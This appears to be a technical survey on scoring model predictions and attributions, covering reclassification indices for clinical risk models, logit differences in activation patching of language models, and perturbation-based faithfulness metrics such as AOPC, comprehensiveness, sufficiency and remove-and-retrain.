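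Suppose half the patients have a true risk of 0.1 and half 0.9, and the old model predicts both correctly. A new model includes a useless marker with three equally common values, which add −1.5, 0 or 1.5 to the log-odds. It adjusts its baseline so that the average prediction in each group stays correct. The predictions in the low-risk group become 0.014, 0.061 and 0.225, so two thirds of these patients move down. In the high-risk group, two thirds move up. Since 90% of events occur in the high-risk group, 63% of events move up, 63% of non-events move down, and the category-free NRI is 0.53. ROC AUC stays at 0.90 and the Brier score worsens from 0.090 to 0.098.

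The IDI is zero in this example because it accounts for the sizes of the changes, which cancel out. It shows no false improvement, but it also fails to show that the predictions have become worse. In the blog post, the NRI for a useless marker averaged close to zero with linear regression, where there is no curve.

Shuffling a feature in a fixed model makes it overconfident in much the same way.

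### Can recalibration rescue the indices?

Defenders of the indices replied that analysts should calibrate the models first. According to *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*, Leening and colleagues argued that any model fitted by maximum likelihood automatically has the correct average prediction, so Hilden and Gerds's example did not apply. Hilden and Gerds maintained that recalibration might not solve every problem.

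A model can show a false improvement even when its average prediction is correct. The model that exaggerated risks of 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.1 has the correct average prediction, 0.5, but an IDI of 0.16. Pepe, Janes and colleagues also found false improvements with ordinary logistic regressions, which normally have the correct average prediction on their training data.

Full logistic recalibration works better, at least for the IDI. It turns 0.9 and 0.1 back into 0.7 and 0.3, and both indices return to zero. In the example with the three-valued marker, recalibration lowers the IDI from 0 to −0.07, correctly showing that the marker made the model worse. But the category-free NRI changes from 0.53 to −0.53, because the new predictions for the middle third of each group move from just one side of the old predictions to just the other. Its sign is now right, but its size is hard to interpret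 when a small adjustment changes it so much.

Cook (2018) makes a similar distinction in *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*. Cook accepts the IDI as a measure of a marker's effect when the models are well calibrated, because in large samples it is equivalent to an improvement in the Brier score, rescaled by the variance of the outcome. The category-free NRI may mislead, especially if the marker isn't normally distributed. Cook recommends starting with a likelihood-ratio test and then checking calibration and discrimination. The NRI with categories is still an option when the categories have an established clinical meaning.

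Newer guidance is stricter: *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* calls the NRI invalid because it is improper, and also classes the discrimination slope, whose change is the IDI, as improper. It considers strictly proper scores, such as log loss and the Brier score, more useful for comparing models than for describing a single model. The version published in The Lancet Digital Health, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists neither the NRI nor the IDI as essential.

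### Logit differences inside language models

Researchers face the same choice of scale when they switch off or replace a component inside a language model. The model computes a logit for every possible next word, then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Adding 3 to every logit therefore changes no probabilities, so the logit of one answer means little by itself. The difference between two answers' logits does have a fixed meaning:

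logit of a − logit of b = log(p of a / p of b)

With only two possible answers, this is the log-odds.

The main argument for logit differences is that the model adds up its components' contributions on the logit scale. *How to use and interpret activation patching* notes that adding 2 to an answer's logit can raise its probability by 1 or 40 percentage points, depending on the starting value. The logit difference changes by the same amount in both cases. The contributions add up only approximately, because many models rescale the total before computing the logits, as *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) acknowledges.

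Changes in probability can also be too small to reveal components that work against an answer. Many experiments start from an altered input on which the correct answer is already unlikely. If a component then lowers the logit difference from −4 to −6, the probability (over just the two answers) falls from 0.018 to 0.002, a drop that is easy to overlook, and accuracy does not change.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) shows that the choice between probabilities and logit differences affects conclusions about where a model stores facts. The experiment restored parts of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, while it was recalling a fact about a named subject. A ratio measured how concentrated the effects were at the last word fragment of the subject's name. When the altered input contained a different subject, the ratio was 4.33 with probabilities and 1.22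 with logit differences. When it contained random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77. Logit differences therefore give much weaker support to an earlier theory that this position has a special role in recalling facts.

This doesn't establish which scale is right, since there is no independent way to know the true location. Saturation could explain at least part of the gap. Raising a logit difference from −6 to −2 adds only 0.12 to the probability, while raising it from −2 to 2 adds 0.76, so measuring in probability gives more weight to components whose restoration makes the answer more likely than its rival.

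Logit differences can also miss some changes because they compare only two answers. If a removal lowers the logits of both answers by 5 and leaves all other logits unchanged, the difference stays the same even though the model may now prefer a third word. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* therefore also reports probabilities. They show whether a change is specific to the answers or affects the whole vocabulary, and they allow comparisons between models whose logits have different scales.

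*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) also uses two measures, for multiple-choice questions with four options. One compares the change in the correct answer's logit with the change in the average logit of all four options. If a component lowers the other three logits by 2 each and doesn't change the correct answer's, the average falls by 1.5, so the correct answer gains 1.5 relative to it. Measuring only the correct answer's logit would miss this effect. The other measure is label-based and records whether the correct answer becomes the top choice.

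### What to report with each scale

Log-odds are a better scale than probability for measuring how much evidence a feature contributes within one model. Because a few extreme predictions can distort the average change, the median change is also worth reporting, along with the number of predictions at exactly 0 or 1. To compare models, an analyst should recalibrate them first or at least report their calibration slopes.

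Changes in probability are easier to interpret when people act on the predicted risks, as when a hospital estimates how many patients will return. Interpreting these changes requires a calibration plot, ideally one with the feature and one without it. If the predictions are overconfident only after shuffling, some of the loss in performance comes from the fixed model still using the shuffled values as if they were informative, and refitting could remove that part. A common older rule is to have at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller class for a calibration plot.

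A shift in predicted probability or log-odds doesn't by itself show whether the feature helps, so the change in log loss or the Brier score is also worth reporting when true outcomes are available.

Even a proper score doesn't show whether predictions are useful for a particular decision. Assel and colleagues imagine a disease that is fatal if missed but easily cured by a fairly harmless treatment. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have it. One test misses 100 of them and gives 40 false alarms, while another misses only 10 and gives 400 false alarms. The second test is clearly preferable, but the first has the better Brier score (0.117 against 0.139), even when each test result is converted into the correct probability of disease. Net benefit subtracts false alarms, weighted by their relative harm, from true positives. If a missed case is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, net benefit is higher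 for the second test (0.169 against 0.098).

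## Curves of probability loss as features are removed one by one

One can test an attribution by removing the features in the order it gives and measuring how quickly the predicted probability falls. The test has five steps:

1. Record the predicted probability of the class that the model chose.
2. Rank the features by their attribution scores.
3. Remove the top-ranked feature and record the probability of the same class again.
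4. Remove the next feature as well, and carry on until none are left.
5. Average the falls from the original probability.

The recorded probabilities make up the perturbation curve, and the average fall is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For a prediction with N features,

AOPC = (1/N) · Σ (f(x) − f(x without the first i features))

Here f(x) is the original output, and the sum runs from i = 1 to N. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) specifies that the class stays fixed throughout, so the curve tracks the original class even after the model predicts a different one.

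### One curve and several scores

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses a four-feature model small enough to work through by hand. Each feature is 0 or 1, and the output is 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄. Removing a feature means setting it to 0. When all features are 1, the output is 1.0. Because the output is a weighted sum, the weights are the correct attribution for this input.

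| Features removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, most important removed first | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Output, least important removed first | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |

When the most important features are removed first, the total fall in predicted probability after each removal is 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The average of these falls, 0.75, is the comprehensiveness score, and higher is better. When the least important features are removed first, the average fall is 0.50. This is the sufficiency score, and lower is better because losing unimportant features should change the prediction little.

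In an additive model, comprehensiveness and sufficiency contain the same information, and the second score can add information only when features interact. The features removed after k steps in one order are the ones that remain after N − k steps in the opposite order, so the falls at those two points add up to the total fall. If the total fall is 1, the two scores add up to 1 + 1/N, or 1.25 here.

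Researchers who work with images more often report the area under the curve. The deletion area is the area under the curve for removing the most important features first, and lower is better. The insertion area comes from starting with nothing and adding the most important features first, and higher is better. If both tests fill the gaps in the same way, the insertion curve is the bottom row of the table read from right to left. Joining the points with straight lines gives a deletion area of 0.375 and an insertion area of 0.625. If f(∅) is the output with everything removed, the conversions are

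deletion area = f(x) − comprehensiveness + (f(x) − f(∅))/(2N)

insertion area = f(x) − sufficiency + (f(x) − f(∅))/(2N)

The last term is at most 0.005 for a curve with 100 steps, so in practice the deletion area is the original probability minus comprehensiveness. Some researchers combine both removal orders by measuring the area between the two curves, which is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, or 0.25 here.

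### Where the scores came from

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, wanted an objective way to grade heatmaps of the image regions behind a prediction, which people could otherwise only judge by eye. They extended an earlier test for binary inputs to colour photographs and used it to compare three kinds of heatmap on three large image collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which all five researchers had helped to invent, did best. It passes the output back through the network and divides it among the pixels. The researchers' average also counts the starting point, where the fall is always zero, so it divides by N + 1 instead of N, which would change the 0.75 in the example to 0.60.

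Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced the deletion and insertion areas in *RISE* (2018). Many earlier studies had checked whether a heatmap fell inside a hand-drawn box around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues objected that a classifier might recognise a car partly by the road beneath it. A heatmap that highlights the road would then be correct but would score badly when compared with a box around the car.

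They filled the gaps differently in the two tests. For deletion, they replaced pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a blurred image, because pasting regions onto a plain canvas can create false evidence, such as an oval region that might look like a balloon. Because the fills differ, the insertion curve is no longer the reverse of a removal curve, and the conversion above holds only for deletion.

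*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts from the real image and tests inputs close to it, while insertion starts far from it, at a black image in that study. The area under the insertion curve can also favour heatmaps that spread importance over more of the image, because they bring in useful secondary regions, while the area under the deletion curve can favour sharper maps.

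*ERASER* (DeYoung and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of texts in which people marked the snippets that support each answer, made comprehensiveness and sufficiency standard for text. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives the original formulas, which use five cuts instead of every step. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in predicted probability after removing the top-ranked 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, and sufficiency is the average fall after keeping only those words. Keeping the top 20% is the same as removing the bottom 80%, so these are still points on the same two curves. Four of the five cuts concern the top 20% of words or fewer, so the score depends mostly on whether the attribution ranks the right words at the top.

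### Perfect explanations with different grades

An AOPC score depends on the model as well as on the attribution. Edin and colleagues show this with another additive model, whose weights are 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. It also outputs 1.0 when all four features are 1, and its weights are again the correct attribution, but most of its output comes from one feature.

| | Evidence spread out | Evidence concentrated |
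|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 |
| Outputs, most important removed first | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0 |
| Outputs, least important removed first | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0 | 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Sufficiency | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Removals needed to bring the output below 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

Both attributions are perfectly faithful, yet the concentrated model scores better on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. A score that counts the removals needed to change the label also favours the concentrated model. If the label changes when the output drops below 0.5, the concentrated model needs one removal and the spread-out model needs two. Edin and colleagues suspected that label-based scores would have this problem but did not test them.

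It may be good for a model to rely on few features, but this isn't a property of the attribution. Edin and colleagues recommend measuring it separately.

Interactions between features cause larger differences. Another of their models outputs 0.7 if x₁ or x₂ is present, plus 0.3 if x₃ or x₄ is present. Removing x₁ alone doesn't change the output because x₂ is still present, and the AOPC is at most 0.6 in any order of removal. If the model instead requires both features in each pair, removing either one loses the pair's whole contribution, and the AOPC is at least 0.65 in any order. The worst possible attribution for the "and" model therefore gets a higher comprehensiveness than the best possible one for the "or" model.

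Edin and colleagues found eleven studies from leading machine learning venues that compared AOPC scores between models. Several proposed ways to train more interpretable models. A higher score might mean that the explanations had become more faithful, or only that the new model relied on fewer words.

### Rescaling each score to its possible range

Normalized AOPC shows where a score lies between the lowest and highest values that any order of removal could produce for that model and input:

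Normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

This formula comes from the paper's algorithm, as the equation printed in the paper mistakenly subtracts the upper limit in the numerator. The correct attributions for the two additive models now both get the best possible scores, 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency.

When features interact, an attribution can't always score perfectly on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In the "or" model, the highest comprehensiveness requires ranking x₁ and x₂ above x₃ and x₄. Removing the features in the reverse order gives a sufficiency of 0.40, although another order would give 0.325. Normalized sufficiency is therefore 0.27 instead of 0, and no change to the attribution could fix this without lowering comprehensiveness.

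The exact version tries every order of removal, which Edin and colleagues count as N! runs of the model for N words, or about 479 million for 12 words. The output depends only on which words are missing, so storing the results would reduce this to 4,096 runs, but even that becomes impractical for a text of ordinary length.

The faster version uses beam search. It builds the orders one removal at a time and keeps only the best B partial orders at each step, where B is the beam size. The best orders are those with the largest total fall so far when searching for the upper limit, and the smallest when searching for the lower. The search takes about B·N² runs. B starts at 1 and is doubled until the limits stop changing. If the beam is too small, the search misses the true extremes, and a good attribution can get a normalized score above 1.

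Edin and colleagues tested twelve language models from the BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families on five datasets. Yelp, IMDB and SST2 contain reviews labelled by sentiment, AG News contains news articles labelled by topic, and SNLI contains pairs of sentences labelled by whether the first implies the second. They explained the predictions with eight attribution methods and usually removed words by replacing them with the mask symbol the models had seen in training.

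The exact limits of comprehensiveness were found for 339 Yelp reviews of at most 12 words. The upper limit was about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A comprehensiveness of 0.25 would therefore be close to the maximum for RoBERTa but low for BERT. The upper limit can be lower when a model still gives the predicted class a high probability with every word masked, because even the best removal order then has little room to reduce that probability.

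The next table shows how closely the rankings before and after normalization agreed for longer texts. It uses Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, ranking models | Comprehensiveness, ranking methods | Sufficiency, ranking models | Sufficiency, ranking methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
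| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

In nine of the ten comparisons, normalization changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of methods. The exception is sufficiency on SNLI, where the order of the models didn't change. The difference is largest for sufficiency on reviews and for comprehensiveness on AG News, where 0.25 means that only about five in eight pairs of models stayed in the same order. For comprehensiveness on reviews, normalization changed little.

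The methods mostly kept their order, as expected. For a single input and model, normalization subtracts the same number from every method's score and divides by the same number, so it can't reorder them. The order can change only in the average over inputs, because each input has its own limits. Edin and colleagues conclude that normalization is unnecessary for ranking methods on one model and dataset, though they tested too few models and tasks to rule out exceptions. They consider it essential for comparing models, even copies of one design trained with different random seeds.

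Normalization had a larger effect on short texts, probably because models don't use most of the words in a long text, according to Edin and colleagues. Suppose each of the two additive models had 96 extra features with a weight of zero. Comprehensiveness would be 0.990 for the spread-out model and 0.996 for the concentrated one. The original gap of 0.15 would almost disappear because nearly every step would come after the four useful features had been removed. ERASER's five cuts would preserve more of the gap, with scores of 0.88 and 0.94.

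Some differences between models remained after normalization. With DecompX, the best of the eight methods, comprehensiveness on long Yelp reviews was 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues suggest that the RoBERTa model may fit the assumptions of attribution methods less well, for example the assumption that features act independently.

The computing time depends mainly on the length of the text and the beam size. With a beam of 5, which was enough for four of the five datasets, finding the limits took about a minute for a text of 100 features and about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens on one A100 graphics processor. AG News needed a beam of 1,000 even though its texts are fairly short. Edin and colleagues suspect that some words in AG News texts matter only in combination. A narrow beam discards a removal order if the first removals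 seem to have no effect, even if the next one would cause a large fall.

### Following the label instead

Decision-flip scores measure when the predicted label changes rather than how far the probability falls. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) defines the simplest one as the percentage of predictions in a dataset that change when only the top-ranked word is removed, so higher is better. Another is the share of words that must be removed, in ranked order, to change the label, so lower is better. Chan and colleagues give a prediction the worst score, 1, if its label never changes.

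A third option is to plot accuracy. *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) masks a growing share of each image's pixels and plots the model's accuracy on the masked images. *TimeREISE* (2022) also uses accuracy, calculating the areas under deletion and insertion curves for time series.

An accuracy curve contains almost the same information as the share of features removed before the predicted label flips. If the model labels a case correctly at first and the label flips once, the case counts as correct until the flip and wrong afterwards. Its contribution to the area under the curve is therefore roughly the share of features removed before the flip. A smooth accuracy curve is the average of these steps over many cases.

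For a single prediction, tracking the predicted label instead of its probability can reverse which of two attributions looks better. The table shows a hypothetical model's predicted probability as the same four words are removed in two different orders, one from each attribution.

| Words removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Attribution B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

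Attribution A identifies the word that matters most, and its comprehensiveness is 0.48, compared with 0.36 for B. But at a threshold of 0.5, the label changes after three removals under B and four under A, so a decision-flip score ranks B higher.

Chan and colleagues found a similar conflict when they compared four attributions for one classifier on the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input, ranked last on sufficiency but first on the decision-flip score, which is the share of words removed before the predicted class changes. Word omission, which measures the fall in probability when each word is removed by itself, ranked first on sufficiency and last on the decision-flip score.

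To find out which scores to trust, Chan and colleagues measured how often a real attribution did better than random numbers on each one. They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two classifiers, BERT and a convolutional network.

| Score | Prefers the real attribution, BERT | Prefers the real attribution, convolutional network | Average runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
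| Label change after removing the top word | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |
| Share of words removed before a flip | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39.4 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |

The top-word test's figures of 8.1% and 10.5% are low because removing one word seldom changes the label under either attribution, and a tie counts as a failure. They don't mean that the test usually prefers random numbers. It is fairer to compare the two probability-based scores with the share of words removed before the label flips. The probability-based scores did better by 6 to 11 percentage points and needed far fewer runs. But another score that uses probabilities, the correlation between each word's importance and the probability left after deleting it, reached only 66.9% with BERT.

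Chan and colleagues also point out that whether the label flips depends partly on the model's default answer. If a classifier labels an empty text positive, deleting words from a positive review may never change the label, however good the attribution is. The default answer also affects comprehensiveness by limiting how far the predicted probability can fall, but the early part of the curve can still distinguish a good attribution from a bad one.

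The experiment favors scores based on probability because all the real attributions in it came from the model's probabilities or their gradients. Word omission, for example, measures the fall in probability when a word is removed. Random numbers are also a weak baseline, so the results don't show which score is better for choosing between two reasonable attributions.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compared eight attribution methods and a random baseline on two language models. Their main scores are soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. To compute them, they blanked out words at random, with probabilities that depended on the attribution scores, and measured how far the model's whole next-token distribution shifted. For classification tasks, they also removed 5% of the tokens at a time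 and recorded label flips, which they considered more robust than changes in probability.

On film reviews with the model Llama 3.1 8B, the two tests put the same three methods on top in opposite orders.

| Method | Softened comprehensiveness | Area under the flip curve |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM (Huang and Chan's own) | 0.437 | 0.215 |
| Attention | 0.433 | 0.257 |
| Value zeroing | 0.420 | 0.262 |
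| Random numbers | 0.412 | 0.177 |

Higher is better in both columns. The labels may not be the cause of the reversal, since the tests also remove words differently and the differences in the first column are small. Huang and Chan attribute Grad-ELLM's lower rank to its dense scores, in which a little noise can swap the ranks of two words.

Value zeroing, which blanks out each word separately and measures the effect, can be beaten on a probability curve when features interact. In the "or" model, blanking out any single feature has no effect, so value zeroing would rank all four features equally and could miss the best order. This contradicts their further claim that value zeroing should in theory be unbeatable on a probability curve, though not necessarily on a flip curve.

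In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared scores from graded and discrete outputs on 350 questions that Llama 3.1 8B had to answer from a passage. For each attribution method, they hid the passage's words from most to least important and then in reverse, and measured the area between the two curves. They did this first with perplexity and then with the overlap between the new answer and the original. Overlap is closer to a label-based measure because it uses only the words the model produces. Both measures ranked the four methods and the random baseline in the same order. The top two methods were too close to separate on either measure, so the agreement shows only that both can detect large differences.

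### Current benchmarks

Most benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 grade attributions by changes in probability. The broadest, *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), covers 13 attribution methods, four models and eight datasets of scanned documents such as forms and receipts. None of its 17 scores counts label flips. AOPC, sufficiency and the area between the two curves all use the predicted class's probability, and they ranked the methods similarly.

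A yes-or-no measure can also fail because slight noise changes its result. One of the 17 scores is 1 if the output changes in only one direction as features are removed in order, and 0 otherwise. Because of noise, nearly every method got 0 most of the time, and Saifullah and colleagues judged the score unsuitable.

Methods can be ranked by AOPC after subtracting the AOPC of a random order, but this doesn't make scores comparable between models. A random order gives 0.625 on average in both additive models, so subtracting it leaves the gap of 0.15 between their scores unchanged. Saifullah and colleagues avoid the problem by ranking the methods separately for each model and dataset, then averaging the ranks.

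Occlusion, which masks blocks of the input and records how the output changes, was the most faithful method overall. The faithfulness scores are also computed by masking parts of the input, with the same replacement values. Edin and colleagues mention the criticism that all such scores may partly measure how closely a method resembles the test, and this criticism applies to occlusion's result.

Removing features in order is also slow. In DocXEval, an ordered score that removed 1% of the features at each step took about 3.1 seconds per prediction, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 seconds for scores that remove random subsets. When a model makes many predictions about one document, such as a label for every word, the random-subset scores can use the same subsets for all of them. The ordered scores need a separate series of removals for each prediction, which made them about 200 times slower.

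Huang and Chan's softened scores address a problem similar to the one behind Normalized AOPC. In the original version, an attribution with higher scores overall kept more words. On film reviews, random numbers kept 80 words on average and got a sufficiency of 0.132 (higher is better here), while DeepLIFT, an established method, kept 20 words and got 0.087. Huang and Chan rescale every attribution to keep the same expected share of words. After rescaling, random numbers had the lowest sufficiency on both models, averaged over five datasets.

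Smaller studies also use the standard scores. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) chose comprehensiveness and sufficiency because they are widely used, and *iFlip* (2026) uses them to compare attribution methods for language models. *MCIR* (2026) compares deletion and insertion curves to check whether a version of its method that needs less computation gives the same explanations as the full one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, lists comprehensiveness and sufficiency as one of several non-equivalent ways to measure faithfulness.

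Studies don't always use probabilities to calculate comprehensiveness and sufficiency. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites ERASER for both metrics but calculates them from the number of predicted labels that change, so its figures can't be compared with ERASER's probability-based ones.

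## What else can lower the probability when a feature is removed

Removing a feature takes away information, but it also creates an unusual input. A photograph full of grey squares is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data, and the predicted probability may fall for that reason alone. This objection applies to every score computed by removing features from the inputs to a fixed model.

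In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in a large photo collection with the average colour. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new models trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held enough information to classify most of the photographs correctly, and much of the original model's drop in accuracy came from testing it on images unlike those it was trained on.

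Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) describe the problem differently in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that with a fixed model, replacing the features undoubtedly caused the fall, but the model's output on strange inputs depends on things it never learned from data. Suppose someone trains the language model BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then removes a word by replacing it with the mask symbol. The explanation compares the model's predicted probability for the word with its prediction for the mask symbol, but no training example contained the mask symbol. The prediction for the mask symbol therefore depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings, which nobody expects an importance score to measure.

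Any such disturbance changes the predicted probability, but it changes the label only if the probability crosses the threshold. Suppose masking an irrelevant word lowers the log-odds by 1.5 just because the input looks odd. If the log-odds start at 3, the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.82 and the label stays the same, so only a probability-based measure wrongly shows the word as influential. If they start at 1, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.38 and the label changes too, so both kinds of measure do.

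Labels don't separate the effect of a strange input from the feature's influence any better than probabilities do, though. If removing a relevant word lowered the log-odds from 3 to 1.5, the label would also stay the same. When many features are missing at once, the strangeness of the input can affect labels just as much, as the drop in accuracy to 0.5% shows.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called remove and retrain, or ROAR. They ranked the pixels of every training and test image with an attribution method, then replaced the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. They trained a network from scratch on the altered training images and measured its accuracy on the altered test images. A steeper fall in accuracy means a better attribution. They tested 18 methods on three image collections and trained five networks for each setting.

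Three standard methods, including integrated gradients, did worse than a random choice of pixels at every level of removal, although they had appeared to work when the researchers didn't retrain the model. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did far better than the random choice.

The researchers also tested the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. They removed the uninformative features first, which is the order the worst possible attribution would give. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, while with retraining it held until only the four informative features remained. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining was wrong, but the original model did rely on the uninformative features. All 16 features share a source of noise much larger than the signal,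 and the best linear model uses the uninformative features to cancel it, so removing them breaks the cancellation. The test without retraining measures how much the original model relies on the removed features, while the test with retraining measures how well a new model can do without them.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one that produced the attributions. It can learn from pixels that the original ignored, and accuracy may not fall until all redundant copies of the same information are removed. For a similar reason, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* limits its framework to tests of a fixed model and leaves out ROAR.

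The new network can also learn from the shape of the gaps. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* describes a classifier that detects whether an object is on the left or the right. A good attribution highlights the object, so removing the highlighted pixels leaves a gap whose position reveals the answer. Accuracy stays high, and the attribution scores poorly as a result. On a collection of small images with ten classes, networks that saw only which pixels were missing reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for complete images. Randomly placed gaps can't reveal the class, so this leak may partly explain why standard methods did worse than random in Hooker and colleagues' experiments.

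### Training the model on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues instead prepare the model for missing words during training. They add a second copy of each text to the training data, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, chosen at random. They then use the same model for the predictions and the test, so they don't need to train another for each attribution method. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. On texts with missing words, accuracy was up to 22.9 points higher than for ordinary models.

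This training also lowered the explanations' scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, Hase and colleagues tried many random selections of words and kept the one with the highest comprehensiveness. That score averaged 0.56 for ordinary models and 0.32 for mask-trained ones. They conclude that high scores are easier to find when the inputs are unlike the training data, because some selections push the probability to 0 or 1.

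However, Edin and colleagues list this study among those that compare models whose scores may have different possible ranges. A mask-trained model has learned to predict from a few words, so removing words may lower its probability less for that reason alone. We therefore can't tell from the drop of 0.24 how much of the ordinary model's score came from the strangeness of text with words removed.

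The main drawback is that someone has to train the model this way, so the method can't explain a model already in use, and a retrained version may rely on different words. Hase and colleagues also can't guarantee that the method removes all influence of the random starting weights.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies a linear correction to its logits to reduce the bias that missing features cause. This correction was enough in the paper's experiments, but according to the paper, the bias may be harder to correct in some kinds of model.

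### More natural replacements

Another option is to fill the gaps less conspicuously. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise, with weights of 1/6 for the four directly adjacent pixels and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves for all the missing values together.

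The table shows the rank correlation between different tests' rankings of eight attribution methods, where 1 means identical rankings.

| Tests compared | Gaps filled with a fixed colour | Gaps filled from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
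| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The paper concludes that retraining is unnecessary with this replacement. Skipping retraining cut the time to evaluate one method from 78 minutes to 33 seconds. Agreement between the tests doesn't prove that the rankings are right, since the tests could share an error. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) adds that the replacement works only for images, because it relies on neighbouring pixels being similar.

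Hase and colleagues compared five ways to remove the same randomly chosen words from the inputs of ordinary text models. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the words with the mask symbol or made the model ignore the missing positions. Replacing a word's internal representation with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask symbol. Averaging the predictions over substitutes proposed by a language model often gave accuracy more than 10 points below the best option. They treat lower accuracy as a sign that the inputs are stranger, but plausible substitutes can also lower accuracy by adding misleading evidence.

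Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, found a similar effect with images. When they replaced parts of an image with patches from other photographs, which look natural alone but don't match the rest of the picture, the original class's probability fell steeply. It stayed highest when an image generator filled the gaps to match their surroundings. Training also mattered. Of two networks with the same architecture, only the one trained on heavily altered images stayed confident when plain patches covered much of the image. How strange a picture looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond to it.

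A natural replacement can also restore the evidence the analyst wanted to remove. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, give the example of a model that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the analyst removes the snow, an image generator fills the gap with more snow. The probability stays high, and an attribution that correctly highlighted the snow scores poorly.

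Picard and colleagues tested 11 replacements on more than 15 attribution methods. The methods' ranking by deletion area varied greatly with the replacement. Their ranking by insertion area was more stable, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data. Replacements that removed more information tended to produce stranger images. For each model, the researchers generated an image that sends no signal to the final layer. Using it as the replacement gave a better compromise between removing information and avoiding strange images, though the procedure isn't guaranteed to find the best such image.

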